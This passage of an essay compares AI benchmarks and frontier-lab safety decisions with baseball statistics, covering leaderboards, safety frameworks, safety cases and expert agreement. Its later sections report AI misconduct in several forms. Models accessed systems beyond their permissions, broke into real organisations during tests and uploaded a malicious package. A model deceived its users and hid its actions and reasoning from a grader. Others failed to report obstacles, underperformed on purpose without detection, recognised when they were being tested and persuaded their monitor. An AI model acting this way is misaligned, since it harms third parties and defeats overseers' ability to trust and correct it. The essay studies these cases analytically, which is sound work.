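Companies can also choose which results to show. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites research showing that selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted the leaderboard's comparisons. If a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. If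 the company publishes only that rating, readers will mistake luck for quality. A baseball club can't select its results this way, because the league counts every game.

Other benchmarks have become too easy. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated, meaning that scores had stopped rising much. If one model scores 96 per cent and another 98, the second makes half as many mistakes, but a few errors in the answer key could account for the whole difference. Fielding percentage had the same defect, since nearly every major-league shortstop makes the routine plays, and good and bad ones differ by only a few errors.

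Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, and model B scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, B leads by 71 to 70. If coding counts for 60 per cent, A leads by 72 to 70.8.

When a combined ranking averages models' ranks instead of their scores, adding weak models can change the order at the top, as Moritz Hardt describes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. If model A beats model B on coding and mathematics, and B beats A on translation, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are then added that come behind both on coding and mathematics but fall between B and A on translation, A drops to fourth on translation and its average rank becomes 2.0. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither A nor B has changed.

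Baseball has a composite index too, wins above replacement, and its two main versions differ by more than 40 wins on Walter Johnson's career. But both versions measure everything a player does in runs. AI benchmarks have no common unit for comparing a point of science with a point of coding, and the right weights depend on what the buyer wants to do. The weights hardly matter when models are far apart in ability, because most benchmarks rank them in the same order, but they matter most between close rivals, where companies advertise a lead.

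### What made baseball easier

Chris Fonnesbeck, a statistician who has worked for several major-league clubs, explains in *The 100-Year Lead*, an episode of the High Signal podcast, why baseball suited measurement so well. The game consists of separate events, most of them between one pitcher and one batter, and each starts from one of the 24 arrangements of runners and outs. The rules have changed so little that a box score from 1920 is still readable and an analyst can put decades of games into one model. There are always new games to test a forecast on, and everybody agrees that a club wants wins.

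People use a general-purpose model for tasks that have no common score, such as repairing a program and explaining a refund policy correctly. Even programmers, who have the most precise tests, don't always agree with their own past decisions about which code to accept.

AI companies also replace their models too quickly for researchers to track them for years. Silver could wait six seasons to see whether scouts or PECOTA had picked the better prospects, and the answer still mattered to clubs because the next year's prospects would resemble the earlier ones. The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025. By the time METR published the results the following March, its maker and its rivals had already released newer ones. A careful test of outcomes will usually describe a model that people are about to stop using. Researchers can still learn how far a particular benchmark tends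 to overstate usefulness, but they have to assume that the next model will resemble the last.

AI is easier to measure than baseball in one respect. A club sees only about 600 turns at bat a year from a hitter, so luck can hide real differences in skill, a problem Bill James called fog. A tester can run a model on the same task hundreds of times and remove almost all the luck, but repetition doesn't help if the task is the wrong one.

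### Why people keep using them

Benchmarks are easy to repeat because, once somebody has written the tests, a computer can quickly mark a new model's code without anyone reading it. METR, by contrast, had to write to maintainers it did not know, pay them by the hour and wait for their reviews, and still covered only 95 tasks.

The rankings can also be more reliable than the scores. Hardt points to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition programs in the 2010s. A program's accuracy on ImageNet did not carry over to other collections of pictures, but the programs' ranking mostly did. Even when researchers built a messy collection on purpose and trained the main programs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. METR's results partly fit this pattern, since the maintainers generally accepted more code from newer models, though less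 than the scores implied. Hardt warns that rankings may not stay this stable now that nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on.

Outsiders can also check a public benchmark and show that it is wrong. Engineers found the hidden function name in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the test, and Desai and colleagues released their data so that others can repeat the comparison. James's readers used public box scores in the same way. But a public benchmark soon leaks into the models' training text, and outsiders can't inspect a secret one. Baseball never had to choose between the two, because everybody could see its records while next season's games remained unknown.

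One solution is to generate new questions for each test. Saxon and colleagues propose that whoever uses a model should write down the rules it must follow, then have another program generate the test cases. An airline could list its refund rules, simulate a new set of confused, angry and dishonest customers before each release, and count the model's promises that break the rules. The score would not measure general intelligence, but the airline would know how reliably the model follows its refund rules.

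## 2023 to 2026: expert judgement in AI safety decisions

A dangerous model may harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a software firm that trusts a misleading coding score wastes some money. The largest developers therefore follow a longer procedure before releasing a model, and benchmark scores are only one part of it. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, state which protections each threshold requires, and be ready to pause if those protections are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments in developers' published policies, including a promise to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities.

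### From test to decision

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches High before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have protections in place during development.

Staff begin with automated tests. They give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, and often switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses to try will look harmless. Specialists then probe it by hand for weaknesses the tests did not cover. Staff and other AI models also read transcripts, step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards. Top management can accept or reject its advice, and a committee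 of the board oversees the decision.

Companies also have to decide how much harm counts as a disaster. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with European and Californian law, states that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the Preparedness Framework's. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

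Some checks now come long before release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI has since required models to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them. Alignment tests check whether a model does what people want and stays within the limits they set, whereas capability tests measure how much it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic runs a 24-hour alignment review before using a model widely inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

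The company does not always make the final decision about a release. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

### When scores reach the ceiling

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99 per cent on a test of unfamiliar puzzles and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as able as the test requires, but not how much more able it is, so a model twice as dangerous would also score 100 per cent.

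OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity after gathering more evidence and running more tests, according to its *Path to Astra*. The threshold contains no number. A Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". People have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected, much as a scout has to decide what a grade of 60 looks like.

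Anthropic had reached the same point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. One of its thresholds was whether a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. In the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, Anthropic reported that the model had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. Their opinion was useful evidence because they knew the work well and had used the model on it, but they were few and worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

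Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold on its tests below each dangerous capability level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level. This prompted further assessment, and Google DeepMind concluded, relying on experts' judgement, that the model had not reached the level itself.

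Developers increasingly write that judgement down as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Hazardous industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write something similar before they continue any large training run, though it concedes that such arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

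Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described writing a safety case in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The team listed nine ways a model acting against its developers' wishes could lead to disaster. It had hoped to organise the evidence loosely under a few headings but ended up defending a few dozen small claims, such as that a particular monitor would catch a particular kind of sabotage. For each of the nine routes, it wrote a couple of pages arguing from those claims that the risk was low. A reader can dispute any single claim more easily than a bare verdict that a model is safe, but the argument covers only the routes the team thought of.

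### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. People expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised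 behaviour.

Ordinary benchmarks reward persistence. If a model needs a file that it has no permission to open, it fails an automated test by stopping to ask, because nobody is there to answer, but it may pass by getting around the restriction. A leaderboard of coding scores could therefore have ranked GPT-6.1 Astra higher for the same habit that led OpenAI to withhold it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI says it had also raised its alignment thresholds after the summer's incidents. But it is unclear from Jain's phrase whether the "bar" was a number OpenAI had fixed beforehand, and Beaumont writes that the company's researchers voiced concerns. The decision probably rested on both measurements and the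 researchers' judgement.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch while it was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This is evidence that commercial pressure does not always decide whether a company releases a model. But it is only one case, and outsiders can't count the doubtful models that a company decided to release.

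The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Releasing it required someone to judge that these mixed results were good enough.

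### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Developers measure a model's hacking ability in capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such exercises, which its evaluation partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the exercises to the internet. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports three incidents, in six runs out of 141,006.

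In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic identified two faults in its models in addition to the security failure of a wrongly connected test environment. These were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published nine days later, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. noze's commentary *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September document contradicts the explanation the company gave in July.

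By September, Anthropic had changed its interpretation of the six runs disclosed in July, though the transcripts were the same. Its interpretation changed because deciding whether a model was honestly mistaken or had talked itself into a convenient belief requires following its reasoning line by line. A count of break-ins would be the same in either case.

The search for incidents depended more on machines. In July Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in that set, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

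Finding all four again is a useful but weak check on the method, because a scan that caught only three-quarters of real incidents would still find all four about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, and noze's commentary describes a case in which the model's own reasoning persuaded the monitor.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. In this case, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access.

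Nine in 43 is about one run in five, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The models and the exercises differed, and in most of the 141,006 runs Claude may never have reached the internet. Each rate depends on the test conditions, as a batting average depends on the pitching a hitter has faced, so neither shows how often Claude misbehaves in general. A company that wanted to set a maximum rate would first have to specify the conditions, and the conditions in these runs had arisen by mistake.

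### The argument for fixed numbers

Supporters of numerical thresholds want the company to write down its limit before anybody knows which model will exceed it, so that commercial pressure doesn't change the limit. Suppose a team has worked on a model for a year, the launch date is set, a rival is ahead, and one test result is worrying but ambiguous. The team will always have a respectable reason to go ahead, such as a flaw in the test or a fix that should arrive next month. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own, but the company's standard still falls a little with every release.

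Outsiders can also check whether a company kept to a numerical limit. According to Theodore Porter, this is why distrusted experts end up with strict rules. A formula also treats similar cases the same way, which Paul Meehl found to be its main advantage over expert opinion.

The most ambitious version starts with a limit on harm. A regulator might cap each model's risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. Engineers would then work out what test results a model needs to stay under that limit, and developers would have to delay any model that fell short, whatever the reason.

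Common thresholds would also ease competitive pressure. In a proposal summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that under shared rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do. It wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

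The companies' own rules support the worry about pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. Both companies could loosen their own written limits, so a numerical limit helps only if somebody outside the company can enforce it.

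### The argument for judgement

The argument for expert judgement starts with how little the tests cover. Before 2026, hardly anyone would have thought to set a limit on how often a model that has been told it is in a simulation attacks a real company. A threshold can catch only a danger that someone has already written a test for, but experts reading transcripts can notice one that nobody expected, as Anthropic's staff did with the motivated reasoning.

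The one-in-10,000 figure is also less objective than it looks. Aviation engineers can estimate such a risk from decades of flights and crashes. Nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate, so the formula would still rely on experts' guesses as inputs, where they would be harder to see.

Using a number to judge something also encourages people to work towards that number. If a company trains a model until its deception score is low enough, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the test doesn't detect. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, would be more dangerous here than in baseball, where a pitcher who trains for speed does throw faster.

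Different measures of safety can also conflict. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Whether it is safer overall depends on how much OpenAI relies on monitoring. OpenAI's answer also included releasing the model to businesses first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, a plan that a threshold on the model alone could not have produced.

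One way to combine fixed tests with expert judgement is to let experts withhold a model that has passed its thresholds but never release one that has failed. Experts could then act on dangers the tests missed, but commercial pressure could not lead them to overrule a failed test. This rule would sometimes hold back a harmless model because of a faulty test, and the company would then have to repair the test and run it again.

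### How often experts agree

Expert judgement is less useful if the verdict depends on which expert the company asked. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdicts varied between experts for a milder kind of harm in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. ImpactBench simulates conversations between a chatbot and an invented teenage or adult user. Another model then judges whether the chatbot did something desirable, such as encouraging the user to reflect, or something harmful, such as encouraging dependence.

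The researchers asked 19 outside experts, mostly in psychology, human-AI interaction and wellbeing, to review samples of these conversations and give their own verdicts. For four of the criteria, four or five experts judged the same conversations. Pairs of experts agreed between 44.4 and 73.3 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had helped a student learn step by step.

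Some of that agreement is luck. If two reviewers each pass 70 per cent of conversations at random, they will still agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, corrects for this:

alpha = (actual agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

Two such reviewers who agreed 73 per cent of the time would score (0.73 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.36. The experts' alphas ran from 0.121 to 0.538. By a common convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.67.

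The automated judge agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3 per cent of cases, more often than the experts agreed with one another. This can happen because a majority cancels out some individual errors. If each expert is right 75 per cent of the time and they err independently, two of them will agree only 62.5 per cent of the time, but a majority of five will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A panel can therefore be much more reliable than its members, provided they don't share the same mistakes. Like scouts who grade players before they see the data, the experts should give their verdicts before they hear anyone else's.

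That calculation assumes there is a right answer. When experts disagree about where healthy encouragement becomes flattery, they may differ in values, and a vote then decides the matter without showing who was correct. The experts also doubted some of the tests. In 33 assessments, they judged the example conversations an adequate test of the criterion 20 times and an inadequate one three times, and were unsure ten times.

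These reviewers were not specialists in catastrophic risk, so the figures may not carry over to people who judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Some questions about cyberattacks have clearer answers, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. Questions about a model's motives, like those Anthropic faced in September, look more like the ones on which the ImpactBench experts disagreed.

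### Writing the experts' criteria down

Experts may agree more often if they share written criteria. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) turned experts' reasoning into a procedure a machine could follow, and tested it on how AI models report the news. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and so has an interest in the result.

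The team began by interviewing senior practitioners about particular AI answers, asking what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group drafted standards from these interviews. The experts' standard for neutrality, for example, was a flowchart that first sorts the user's question by type. If the user asks for an argument on one side, the model may supply it. If the question contains a false premise, the model has to correct it without overcorrecting. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and a senior expert resolved disagreements. Finally, the team built an automated judge and adjusted it until it reproduced the resulting verdicts, leaving the standards unchanged.

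The table shows results on answers the team had set aside for testing. The last column combines how often the judge's verdicts were right with how many of the true cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Automated judge against settled verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | .83 | .81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | .69 | .97 |
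| Whether the answer is neutral | .72 | .86 |
| Which political side it favours | .65 | .79 |

Three of the four alphas pass the .67 mark and all are higher than any in ImpactBench, though sorting sources into six types is easier than judging a conversation's effect on a teenager. The team also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own rules for judging sources without seeing the experts' standards. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agents' agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was .03 and .30, while the expert-guided judge's was .79. The comparison somewhat favoured the team's judge, which had been tuned on the experts' verdicts, while the agents got no verdicts and only one chance to revise. The expert-guided judge's correlation with the experts on which whole answers had good sources was only .37.

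Jack Sawyer recommended much the same division of labour between experts and formulas in 1966. A safety team could use the method to write down what counts as exceeding an instruction, then apply the rule to millions of transcripts, more than any staff could read. But the judge learns to repeat the panel's opinion, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might set different standards. They also plan to stop forcing every disagreement into a single label, since the disagreement may be informative. In a safety review, one expert's concern may deserve more weight than the judgement of four colleagues who see no problem.

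### Too few disasters to learn from

Goldfarb and colleagues justify using experts by Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, which are regular surroundings and long practice with feedback. They suggest that medical diagnosis and intelligence analysis may meet these conditions. Judging the risk of an AI catastrophe meets them poorly. A scout might wait ten years to see about three of his recommended players reach the majors, but a safety expert may go a whole career without seeing the disaster he is trying to prevent, and so learn little about whether his warnings were sound.

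The expert also can't learn from the models he rejects. A club that passed over Albert Pujols could watch him hit home runs for another team, but when a company shelves a model, nobody sees what it would have done in public. An expert who is always too cautious therefore never finds out. When a release goes well, he can't easily tell whether the model was safe or the company was lucky.

Even large automated tests can miss rare harms. If a model does something serious once in 23,500 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it 96 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If 54,000 runs produce no incident, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 18,000. A model used ten million times a day could still cause more than 500 incidents daily.

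Safety experts get quick feedback on parts of the job. A specialist who tries to talk a model out of its safeguards knows within minutes whether he has succeeded, much like a scout practising with a stopwatch. Near misses such as the summer's break-ins also provide some feedback, if companies record them and check which reviewers had expected them. The Cincinnati scout Hank Sargent checked his own reports this way every year. Companies could also ask reviewers to predict, before release, how often monitors will flag a model in its first month, and score the predictions. That would at least show whose judgement about common, minor faults is reliable.

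### Models that recognise a test

Baseball scouts usually don't mind that a player knows they are watching, because they want to see his best. This is a problem when they judge his makeup, meaning his character and temperament, because any boy can behave well for an afternoon. Scouts therefore also talk to his coach and school counsellor. Alignment testers face a similar problem, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

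*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could tell tests from real conversations much better than chance, though not as well as people. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when testers pushed it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model otherwise broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

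Reading a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable check. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a training episode in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from the grader and left that reasoning out of its notes.

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude made the opposite error. Its instructions described a simulation, and it went on treating real companies' systems as part of the exercise. A model that mistakes a test for real life may behave as it would with users, but mistaking real life for a test may lead it to do things it would otherwise refuse. A score therefore measures the model's behaviour under one belief about its situation. Watching models in real use is the equivalent of talking to the coach, and OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools.

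### Who can see the records

Bill James could check a general manager's trades because newspapers printed the box scores. AI developers keep private the transcripts that would let anyone check a release decision, partly to protect users' privacy and to avoid publishing successful attacks, so outsiders see only summaries. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a rationalist forum post about the 2025 rules, called for transparent outside audits, or at least for statements of which attacks testers had tried and how they had failed.

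When baseball's official statisticians would not share their play-by-play accounts, James's readers scored the games themselves. AISI is in a somewhat similar position. It found Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in its own tests and published a report on 4 August, then published an independent report alongside Anthropic's in October. But unlike James's readers, who needed only a ticket or a television, an institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

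Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the four incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators, for eight weeks with the option to extend. The arrangement helped before the investigation had properly begun, because Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts, and through them the fourth incident, while assembling material for METR.

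According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline carries out the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as they choose their accountants, which gives auditors who want to keep their clients a reason to be lenient.

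Auditors also depend on what employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

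Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher who passes them on carelessly may deserve to lose his job. But whatever the investigation found, other employees will judge for themselves how risky it is to speak to an evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduced that uncertainty by stating that employees may share confidential information. The accord's standards for internal controls could require the same permission at all six companies.
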